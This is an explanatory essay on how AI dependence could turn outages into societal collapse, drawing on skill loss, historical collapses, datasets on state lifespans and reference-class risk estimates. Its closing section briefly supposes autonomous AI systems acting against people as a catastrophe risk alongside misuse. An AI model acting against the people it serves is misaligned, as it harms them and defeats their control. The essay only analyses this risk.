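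AI can also find weaknesses before they cause harm, which bears directly on Manheim's third assumption. If hidden faults became easy to find, companies could add only the backup they needed instead of paying for general resilience. Manheim mentions mathematical proofs that software is safe as a possible way to offset growing fragility. But maintainers still have to repair the faults AI finds, and attackers can use AI too. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that they believe defenders have only a short time before AI-powered attacks become more sophisticated.

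Using AI to speed up repairs can reduce total downtime but make the longest outages longer. Suppose a service fails ten times a year and engineers take 8 hours to restore it each time, or 80 hours in total. With AI they need only 2 hours, but one of the ten failures now comes from the AI system itself, and engineers who have come to rely on it need 24 hours to restore service without it. Total downtime falls by almost half, to 9 × 2 + 24 = 42 hours, but the longest outage triples from 8 hours to 24.

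Whether that is a good exchange depends on the service. It is good for an online shop, but a hospital whose emergency supplies last 12 hours is no longer safe under the new arrangement, even though its average reliability has improved.

### What would turn an outage into a collapse

The harm from an outage can rise sharply once essential supplies run out. If a city's shops hold five days of food, a four-day failure of the software that schedules deliveries is expensive and frightening, but people can still eat. Once the food runs out, people may leave or stay home to look after their families, including some of the drivers and engineers needed to restore deliveries. An AI failure would become this serious only if it disrupted services people need to live, outlasted the available supplies, and left no adequate substitute.

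Even then, it would be a disaster but not yet a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four steps: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover. They insist that each step needs its own explanation, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the whole sequence. The outages since 2024 are evidence for only the first two. In every case engineers or officials stepped in, and the organisations that provided the services were still there to resume them.

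Under Tainter's definition, a collapse would require a lasting loss of that organisation. The most plausible route to collapse is a failure that also disables the means of repair. A power company needs communications to coordinate a restart, and the communication network needs electricity. If grid operators also came to rely on an AI model to balance supply and demand during the restart, they would need the model's data centre running before they could restore its power. A separate electricity supply for the data centre would remove this circular dependency, as would a restart procedure that does not use the model. Either would have to be ready before the failure, and operators would need to have practised using it.

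## Losing the skills needed to manage without a system

A restart procedure is of little use if nobody has practised it for twenty years. Fallback capacity means the skills, stocks and simpler methods that let a service continue when its main system fails. People usually lose it without deciding to. They stop using the old method because a new system works well, and for some years they could still return to it. Then suppliers stop selling its tools, the people who taught it retire, and nobody trains replacements. If the new system fails after that, people can't go back to the old method. A failure that would otherwise have lasted a week can become permanent if the people who repair the system also relied on it.

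People can lose the information they need before they lose their skills. Manheim describes a dairy farm that once kept its orders on paper and now keeps them in software on remote servers. If the servers stop working, the farmer still knows how to look after cows, but may not know how much feed is left or how much to order.

Specialisation speeds up the loss. When every household makes its own pots, the craft survives the death of any one potter. If a single workshop supplies fifty villages, its pots may be better and cheaper, but the villagers forget how to make their own, and the craft then depends on a handful of potters and their customers. A potter who can't reach the market has to farm instead, and has no reason to train an apprentice.

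### Writing in Greece and crafts in Britain

Mycenaean officials wrote Greek in Linear B, a script with about 90 syllable signs and additional signs for goods. Almost all the surviving texts are palace records, and at Pylos a few dozen people wrote nearly all of them. The script vanished with the palaces after about 1200 BC. The Greeks did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, around 400 years later.

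People probably stopped needing Linear B before they forgot it. Without palace stores to record, scribes had little reason to teach it. Knowledge of the script then disappeared, and nobody could read the tablets until Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. But when Greeks wanted to write again, they found a script much easier to learn, so losing Linear B itself may have done them little harm.

Greek potters, by contrast, kept using the wheel, and from about 1050 BC they had a faster one. Villagers still needed pots after the palaces had gone. On Cyprus, where towns survived, people went on using a script related to Linear B. These comparisons suggest that a skill was safer when more than one institution needed it. The evidence is incomplete, though, because Linear B tablets survive only where fires baked the clay, and any writing on wood or leather after 1200 BC would have left no trace.

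Britain lost many everyday skills after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how wheel-thrown pottery disappeared for roughly three centuries, along with everyday coin use and most building in brick and mortared stone. He argues that the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans arrived. He attributes this to specialisation. Under Roman rule, people had come to buy goods from distant professionals, and the older local skills and networks had faded.

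The three losses had different causes. Coins reached Britain mainly as pay for soldiers and officials, so their use ended when the state stopped sending them, regardless of whether people knew how to mint them. People still needed pots and made them by hand, but few places had enough customers to support a full-time potter with a wheel.

Building is the clearest evidence of lost knowledge, because people wanted stone buildings again before they had recovered the skills to make them. In the 670s, the abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church at Monkwearmouth in north-east England. Bede, who grew up in Biscop's monasteries, records that Biscop had to bring masons from Gaul. Biscop also sent for glaziers, whose craft Bede says was unknown in Britain.

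Ward-Perkins's evidence is strong for pottery and building but weaker for skills that leave few remains. A timber hall that took expert carpentry to build may survive only as holes in the ground. The loss of skills was also uneven. Gildas wrote elaborate Latin in sixth-century Britain, where the Church still needed people who could read and write it. Britain recovered masonry because Gaul had kept the skill. Such a recovery would not be possible if every country lost the same skill at once.

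### A model of how skills disappear

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that a skill can decay simply because too few people share it. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who does better. The average skill then changes like this:

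Change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another. α measures how far a typical learner falls short when copying a skill, so it is larger for skills that are harder to copy. β measures how much learners' results vary. The skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

The table shows this calculation with β set at 1. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 relevant learners, and the starting figure of 4,000 is illustrative.

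| Difficulty (α) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 | Change per generation with 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 230 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | About 620 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | About 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7. When the group shrinks from 4,000 to 800, simple skills keep improving but the hardest skill decays, even though nobody has become less intelligent or stopped trying.

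Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. At one site, there were 3 stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool about 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Henrich argues that the cold climate can't explain the loss, since the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place and made bone-tipped arrows, nets and sewn clothing.

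Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If the model were right, they should have lost these harder skills before they lost bone points.

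Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that people copy the best performer, because children in small societies learn largely from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learners often start with a parent and then turn to someone better. In the original model, if people copy the best performer only a tenth of the time, the skill changes a tenth as fast, but the number of learners needed stays the same. This defends the mathematics well. They leave Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that answering this part of the critique requires a detailed review of the evidence, and add that little in the theory depends on this one case.

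The wider evidence is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that also considered other explanations, such as a risky environment, only two of which found an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues object that a census does not show how many people learn from one another.

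Laboratory results conflict as well. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups kept complex skills better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which paper planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person could study one earlier maker's work, but not when they could study two or four. Participants who saw more planes may have had too much to remember.

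Henrich's model therefore shows how a skill could decay in a small group, but Tasmania is poor evidence that this happened. The model also can't be used to work out how many surgeons or engineers a country needs. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation reduces the number of people who share a skill but gives each of them more time to practise, and the extra practice can more than make up for the smaller number. The number of people may matter more for the work that specialists rely on. Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argue that population size becomes important when the support system for a technology needs many people. A few experts could preserve the knowledge of how to make computer chips, but they could not run the mines, chemical plants and factories that supply a chip maker.

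### What experiments on AI and skill have found

The best-known evidence that AI weakens expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Zhou (2025) reviews their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

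The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

The two periods were not randomly assigned, and their patients differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences and still found a decline, but Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on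 whether doctors who use AI perform worse without it.

A newer field trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

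| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. But they would normally have improved with practice over those months, and that improvement could hide a small loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a loss either, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

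Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If the loss of skill fades with practice, it would matter most at the start of an outage, before doctors had readjusted to working without AI.

AI may be a bigger problem for people learning a new skill than for people keeping an old one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

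According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on finding and explaining errors, the skill a programmer needs when an AI's code goes wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Programmers without AI made more mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by fixing them.

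How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. The trial also measured understanding only minutes after a short task, when people had been told to work fast, so it can't show whether a programmer who uses AI for a year ends up less skilled.

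### From one person's skill to a society's

A doctor who is out of practice can regain a skill by practising, but a profession can't regain it that way once nobody is left who knows the old method. This can happen even if no individual ever loses the skill.

Suppose a country has 10,000 doctors spread evenly over careers of 40 years, and from now on every new doctor trains only with AI. After 20 years, half of the doctors can still work without it, and all of them are in the second half of their careers. After 40 years, none are left. Tests of experienced staff could miss this decline because those doctors might be as good as ever. To detect it, researchers would have to test the newest doctors. The Norwegian trial did not include them. Even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

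Shen and Tamkin cite a related study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it, so Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had lost no skills, since they had never been able to do the work themselves. But a company that staffed its data team with them would have nobody to do the work if the AI became unavailable.

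Jonathan Blow, who designed the video games *Braid* and *The Witness*, applied this kind of reasoning to software in a 2019 talk, *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization*. He argued that technology decays unless each generation works to pass it on, and pointed to lost achievements such as the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device that predicted the positions of the sun and moon. Programmers now build on layers of older code that few of them understand. In his view, software has been getting worse for years, and faster computers have hidden the decline.

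Blow's analogy is only partly good. Software, like pottery, depends on knowledge that people pick up from one another, and a programmer who uses only the top layer has no reason to learn the ones below. But perhaps only a few workshops could make something like the Antikythera mechanism, while the lower layers of software exist in millions of copies, and companies pay specialists to maintain them. Slow or unreliable programs are also weak evidence of lost skill, because a company may know how to write better ones and prefer to spend the money on new features. Blow's claim would be stronger if faults in the lowest layers were taking longer to repair each decade, or if the specialists were retiring without successors.

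### Records, tutors, local models and drills

Modern societies have ways of keeping skills that Mycenaean scribes and Romano-British potters lacked. Each protects against some failures and not others.

| Safeguard | Helps if | Doesn't help if |
|---|---|---|
| Printed instructions and records | The AI, the network or the power fails | Nobody has the practice or tools to follow them |
| AI tutoring | Staff used it to learn before the failure | They need it for the first time during the failure |
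| AI models stored on local computers | The supplier or the network fails | The power fails, or the computers break and nobody can replace them |
| Regular drills | Any of these fails for as long as staff and supplies last | The failure needs more trained people than there are |

Written records are cheap and last a long time, but they preserve knowledge only for people who can use them. Linear B tablets survived for more than 3,000 years, but no one learned to write from them. Biscop instead brought in masons, who could show local people how to do the work.

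AI could take over part of that teaching role. A patient tutor that knows thousands of crafts would be a better source of instruction than most societies have had after a collapse. The programmers who asked their assistant about concepts show that people can learn while using AI. But a tutor can't supply equipment such as a kiln, or the years of practice that some skills take.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Neither a supplier's bankruptcy nor a government order to the supplier would switch off copies that people already have. A hospital could run a copy on its own computers with its own generator, but it would have to test the model on its own work beforehand. A copy of the model it already uses would have the same flaws. Local models protect well against losing a supplier but poorly against losing electricity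 or the supply of chips for years.

Drills are the most direct way to keep a skill, but in medicine they can put patients at risk. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If a clinic with those results worked without AI one day in twenty, it would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients out of every 100 it saw on those days, or 0.4 out of every 100 overall. The number could be lower, since Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit from AI in a three-month trial. A clinic could also avoid the risk by having doctors practise on recorded examinations with known answers.

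### What a test should measure

A test of fallback capacity would remove the AI without warning, in a simulation or a small part of the service. It would measure how much essential work the staff could still do, how accurately, and for how long. The test would have to include the newest staff and take away everything that relies on the AI, including records and schedules.

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans to read each day, 50 of them urgent. Its ten radiologists can read all 100 with AI, but only 60 without it, or 6 each. In an outage they could still read the urgent scans, though the backlog would grow by 40 a day. If the hospital had cut its staff to eight because AI saves time, they could read only 48 a day without it, and some urgent patients would have to wait. Each radiologist would be as skilled as before, so testing individual skill would not reveal the problem.

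The hospital also needs to know which 50 scans are urgent. If the AI normally sorts them, the radiologists might spend the first day reading the wrong ones. And if the hospital plans to send patients elsewhere, it should run the test with neighbouring hospitals, because hospitals that use the same AI could all lose it on the same day.

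## How often societies collapse, how many die and how they recover

A country can't rehearse a collapse the way a hospital can practise working without AI for a day, so estimates of how likely a collapse is, and how bad it would be, have to come partly from past societies. Researchers have compiled several large collections of cases, but most of the events in them were not collapses.

### What the datasets count

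*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and take resources from them by force. He counts a state as ended when experts roughly agree that its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. So a Roman state ended when the republic became an empire, and a Chinese state ended when a warlord replaced the ruling family. Kemp has marked the Chinese changes of dynasty, but he hasn't yet sorted the endings by what happened or why.

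Kemp left out 30 societies, including the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and the Maya, because he could not tell whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. He also left out city-states.

Kemp (2025), in *Goliath’s Curse*, puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires covering more than a million square kilometres at 155. Lifespans ranged from four years, for China's Later Han dynasty, to more than a thousand for the Byzantine Empire. He says most states did not end in societal collapse, which he defines as a fairly rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together, so the 326-year average does not measure how long societies last before they collapse.

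In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) studied crises instead of states. To avoid relying on a few well-known cases like the fall of Rome, they compared 168 periods of turmoil, from prehistory to the industrial age, and recorded what followed each one, such as a war, an epidemic or a new constitution. The consequences were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and the team concluded that there is no typical crisis.

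Jehn's *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis* reports that the median crisis lasted 22 years and that about half of the crises brought some kind of civil war. Only about 5% resulted in some kind of collapse. If that share applies to all 168 cases, there were about eight collapses, too few to establish which kinds of society are most at risk. The true share may be lower, because a crisis that a government defused early is less likely to have left a record.

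### Whether states weaken with age

In an earlier study that Kemp describes, Samuel Arbesman examined 42 empires between 3000 BC and 600 AD and found that one that had lasted 200 years was no more likely to end than one that had lasted 20. Tainter's theory implies that a society should become more fragile as it adds complexity, in which case old states should be more likely to end than young ones.

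Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with a larger sample. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 states from before 1800. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so very few live past 100.

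The title of Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) is misleading because 200 years is the age at which the risk of collapse stops rising, not the average lifespan. Resource also quotes Scheffer as finding very little difference between forms of government.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why states weaken: environmental damage, growing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Growing complexity is Tainter's explanation, but the ages of states alone can't show which is right. Conquests and coups also count as endings, so the result is evidence about governments more than about societies.

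The curve may understate the risk to young states, because a kingdom that lasted ten years in the third millennium BC could easily have left no trace and so be missing from the data.

The risk among older states is also hard to interpret. Suppose half of all states face a 1% chance of ending each year and the other half face 0.1%, and that these chances never change. The average risk starts at 0.55%. After 200 years, only 13% of the fragile states remain, compared with 82% of the sturdy ones, so the average risk among the survivors has fallen to 0.23% even though no state has become safer. The average risk among old states could therefore stay level even while each of them is getting weaker.

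### Deaths, departures and missing records

Large losses of life have often come without a collapse. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. Kemp's dates and the survival analysis cannot be used to estimate death tolls, because they record when states ended, not how many people died.

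Population estimates for individual cities can show a large fall without showing how much of it was due to deaths. Kemp reports that the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to about 30,000, a fall of 97%. Hunger, disease and war caused some of this fall, but many people also had good reason to leave when the tax system stopped bringing goods from Africa, on which the city partly depended.

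Cahokia, near the Mississippi in what is now Illinois, had 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height, around 1050 to 1100 AD. After the first signs of trouble, its population halved within fifty years. That is a loss of about 1.4% a year, which could happen without a massacre if a few families left each season. A little over a century later, the city and a large area around it were empty.

The clearest evidence of killing at Cahokia comes from its period of growth. One mound contains 272 burials, many of them ritual sacrifices, including a pit with 53 women. The city's rulers were still powerful enough to stage these funerals. Researchers who measured violence only at the end of a society would miss such deaths and exaggerate how much worse life became when the rulers lost power.

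Archaeologists usually estimate populations by counting houses, graves and broken pots. After Roman rule, Britain's simpler pots and timber buildings would have left much less to find even if the population had stayed the same. Some of the apparent fall in population may therefore only reflect people leaving fewer durable remains. Such counts are least reliable for periods when a society was becoming simpler.

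### Did the survivors grow taller?

Kemp thinks collapse left many ordinary people better off. Part of his evidence is that people grew taller and healthier after some collapses, including those of the Bronze Age. Farmers who no longer had to feed a ruling class could have eaten more of what they grew.

The largest body of evidence is Roman. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) gathered bone measurements from about 10,000 skeletons covering every period of Roman history. They combined the measurements into a score for physical condition, without estimating height. The score declined until the first century AD and improved afterwards, so Romans were in the worst condition when their empire was most prosperous and crowded.

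This supports Kemp's view that a powerful empire can be bad for its people's health. It gives much less support to the idea that collapse improved their health, because the improvement began more than three centuries before 476. Health also moved in the opposite direction to wages and diet, whereas poor health should have gone with poor diets if rulers had been taking people's food. ACOUP reports that Jongman and colleagues attribute the poor health to disease, which spread more easily in dense towns with busy trade.

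The timing is in dispute. A chart in Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* shows a proxy for height staying low from about 150 BC to 400 AD, then rising sharply as western Roman power fails. That would fit Kemp's account much better.

England does not fit this pattern. Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli estimated heights from thigh bones and found that people grew taller under Roman rule and shorter in the early Middle Ages. Men's average height rose from 167 to 170 cm between 200 and 410 AD, according to the University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman’s average height over 2000 years*. Heights started to fall only in about 600, nearly two centuries after the Romans left, so the end of Roman rule is not an obvious cause of the decline.

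Skeletons can also mislead. In an invented example, 50 of a town's 100 children would grow to 160 cm and the other 50, who are better fed, to 170 cm, for an average of 165 cm. A famine then kills 30 children in the first group and 10 in the second. The 60 survivors grow to an average of almost 167 cm, so the town's adults are taller even though 40% of its children died. Specialists call problems of this kind the osteological paradox. *Frailty or resilience?* explains that hidden differences in people's risk of dying make health hard to judge from bones unless researchers correct for them.

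A careful excavator might notice that children are missing from a cemetery, but children's bones often do not survive. At Thessaloniki in Greece, the skeletons of infants under three were on average 8% complete, and children under ten were underrepresented in three of the periods that *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* compares.

Burial customs also bias the skeletal evidence. Wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, so they are missing from samples of skeletons, while wealthy Christians later buried theirs. The average skeleton could therefore look healthier in the later period even if nobody had become healthier. Jongman and colleagues dismissed this explanation because it would require class to matter more than period. ACOUP replies that class may well have mattered more, since a rich Roman and a rich man of the ninth century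 both probably ate more meat than any peasant.

The height evidence is good enough to rule out the assumption that everyone suffers when an empire weakens, but it can't show that collapse was good for people on balance, partly because the average heights leave out those who died young.

### How long recovery took

Whether and how quickly a society recovered depends on which part of it is considered. Greece went without writing for about 400 years, and Britain without wheel-thrown pottery for about 300. Rome's population eventually recovered, and the city now has 2.8 million people. Nobody rebuilt Cahokia, and Native Americans of the area have no stories about it, but much of the wider culture it pioneered lasted for centuries in other communities. The Inca state fell in the sixteenth century, but about 10 million people still speak its language, Quechua.

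Recent recoveries were much faster than the one after Rome fell. Manheim's *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* (2020) gives the examples of Europe after the Second World War and the former Soviet bloc after communism. Living standards fell steeply in both, but recovered within about a lifetime because a larger world economy absorbed the shock. After Rome, a series of successors tried to build on what was left, and several collapsed before they reached the Roman level.

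No past collapse came close to ending humanity, mainly because none was global. Stephen Davies, who compares crises across history, notes that even severe crises that struck several places at once were confined to parts of the planet. Most people also grew their own food, so they could survive the fall of their government. Toby Ord adds in *The Precipice* (2020) that isolated peoples established civilisation independently at least seven times, which suggests that survivors could probably do it again.

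The absence of any extinction from the historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have been left to write one down. The many collapses that people survived are more informative, because historians can observe a collapse that kills a third of a region's people.

Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a modern collapse would lead fairly directly to human extinction, and discussed the results with Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. She argues that a catastrophe would probably damage some regions far less than others, and that even 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. She also recommends preserving knowledge and resources for survivors in advance.

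Even if extinction is unlikely, the population could take a very long time to recover. If 300 people increased by 1% a year, they would need about 1,700 years to reach 8 billion, which is longer than the time since Rome fell. Rodriguez calls her work a first step and leaves out the danger that survivors might live on indefinitely without regaining advanced technology.

### How the reference class changes the estimate

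A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new event from how often similar events occurred. The choice of class can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. The first three rates below are invented round numbers that illustrate this, and the last comes from *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.

| Event | Assumed record | Chance within 30 years |
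|---|---|---|
| A particular state ends | Mean lifespan of 300 years | 9.5% |
| A large regional collapse | Two in 3,200 years | 1.9% |
| A global collapse | None in 5,000 years | 0.6% |
| A catastrophe kills 10% of humanity within a decade | 0.2% a year | 5.8% |

The first two rows assume that the risk is the same every year. With a mean lifespan of 300 years, the yearly rate is 1/300, and the chance of at least one event in 30 years is:

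1 − e^(−30/300) = 9.5%

This figure includes every coup and conquest. If only one in ten endings was a collapse, the chance falls to about 1%. The original figure also doesn't account for Scheffer and colleagues' finding that the risk depends on a state's age.

The second row counts only the collapses of the Late Bronze Age and the Western Roman Empire, which are the ones Europeans remember best and a poor sample of those that happened. Adding the Maya would raise the result from 1.9% to 2.8%, and a historian of China or India could add more collapses.

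For an event that has never happened, the observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that it is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not. The chance for the next year is then:

(0 + 1)/(5,000 + 2) = about 0.02%

Over 30 years, that comes to about 0.6%. But a collapse could hardly have been global before there was a global economy, and if only the last 200 years count, the same rule gives 13%. The second figure is higher because the shorter period provides less evidence of safety, not because the risk has risen. With less evidence, the result depends mostly on the imaginary cases.

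The rate of 10% catastrophes in the last row is also based on very little history, because 0.2% a year since 1500 corresponds to about one event.

Other rules of thumb do no better. Lindy's Law holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue, which is the opposite of ageing. The doomsday argument estimates how long humanity has left from how long it has existed. Roman finds that Lindy's Law and a version of the doomsday argument give future lifespans that vary by a factor of at least 1,000, a range too wide to be much use to a government.

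None of these figures is conditional on AI. Someone who believed that dependence on AI would double the yearly risk could multiply each rate by two, but the choice between the first and third rows already changes the answer sixteenfold. The doubling would also have to come from evidence about AI, since the record contains none. (The 2022 forecast of a 31% chance of Western collapse by 2033 implies a yearly risk about ten times the rate at which states end in the first row, and most of those endings were not collapses.)

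### Is the record a lower bound?

Manheim argues that the historical evidence is partial, and that people should treat it as a lower bound on the risk of collapse rather than a strong guide to it. Many collapses left few records. He also thinks many conquered states were probably close to collapse already, but historians count them as conquests because a neighbour took them over first. Today's civilisation has no outsiders to take it over, so a failing world order might fall apart instead.

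A commenter on Manheim's post compared his argument to saying that heart attacks are more dangerous than they look because some people die in car accidents first. That would matter only if car accidents were becoming rarer. Manheim accepted a clearer version of his claim, that conquest used to prevent some collapses and may no longer do so. The commenter added that invasions also caused collapses, as in the Western Roman Empire, and could easily have caused more than they prevented. If so, a world with fewer invasions would be safer than the record suggests.

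The commenter's objection is strong enough that "lower bound" is an overstatement. Missing records make collapses look rarer than they were, while counting coups and changes of dynasty as collapses makes them look more common, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Manheim's concern is also compatible with the more hopeful work of Ord and Rodriguez, because he writes largely about how often collapse happens and they write about what happens to humanity afterwards. Extinction could remain improbable even if collapse is more likely than history suggests.

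### What interdependence and modern weapons change

Global connections help a single failing country recover, as they did after the Second World War, but if all countries failed together, none would be left to help. Manheim observes that Rome could take over from Greece, but that a global collapse would plausibly leave no successor.

Most people in industrial countries couldn't feed themselves without the wider economy, so even exact death tolls from ancient collapses would be a poor guide to the death toll of a modern one.

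Weapons make the difference larger. When the Western Roman court lost control of its army, the soldiers could seize land in Italy but could not harm China. Kemp counts about 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads and at least a dozen occasions when the world came very close to nuclear war. A nuclear-armed state that broke up today could lose control of weapons that can destroy cities on another continent. A local collapse could then become a global disaster even if no failures spread through trade.

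Scheffer is uncertain about the net effect. He told Resource that modern technology and economic cooperation may stabilise states, and that past results are no guarantee for the future. But he told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. Both statements are reasonable, but neither establishes how large the risk is.

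### Whether history makes structural causes the main danger from AI

Some writers argue that because societies have so often broken down without a single culprit, structural causes are likely to be the main source of AI catastrophe, ahead of deliberate misuse or an AI system that acts against people.

History supports part of this. The landowners who came to terms with Germanic kings weren't trying to end the Roman state, and no Bronze Age ruler set out to destroy the trading system he profited from. Washington State University quotes the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, as saying that outside shocks are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down. A great deal of evidence suggests that structural collapse is plausible.

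But the same cases include many deliberate attacks. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest and coups among the immediate causes of states ending, alongside earthquakes and droughts. Someone deliberately burned Ugarit, and the Vandals intended to take Carthage. MOROS doesn't record why states ended, so nobody can apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause to its hundreds of cases or say what share of past collapses was structural.

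A deeper problem with the comparison to autonomous AI is that no past society had a machine that could make plans and act on them, so none could have collapsed because of one. Suppose a town kept careful records of its fires for 300 years before anyone installed electricity. The records would list fires caused by candles, stoves and arsonists, but none caused by faulty wiring. An insurer would be wrong to conclude from this that wiring was a minor risk, because the records would be the same however dangerous wiring was.

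For the same reason, the record of collapse can raise or lower an estimate of structural risk, but it can't rank that risk against dangers that did not exist in the past. Suppose someone used history and evidence about present dependence on AI to estimate a 2% chance of a structural collapse involving AI within 30 years. Structural collapse would be the main source of AI catastrophe if misuse and autonomous AI each had a 1% chance, but a minor one if autonomous AI had a 10% chance. The estimate for autonomous AI has to come from tests of AI systems and from what the people who run them can control, not from archaeology.
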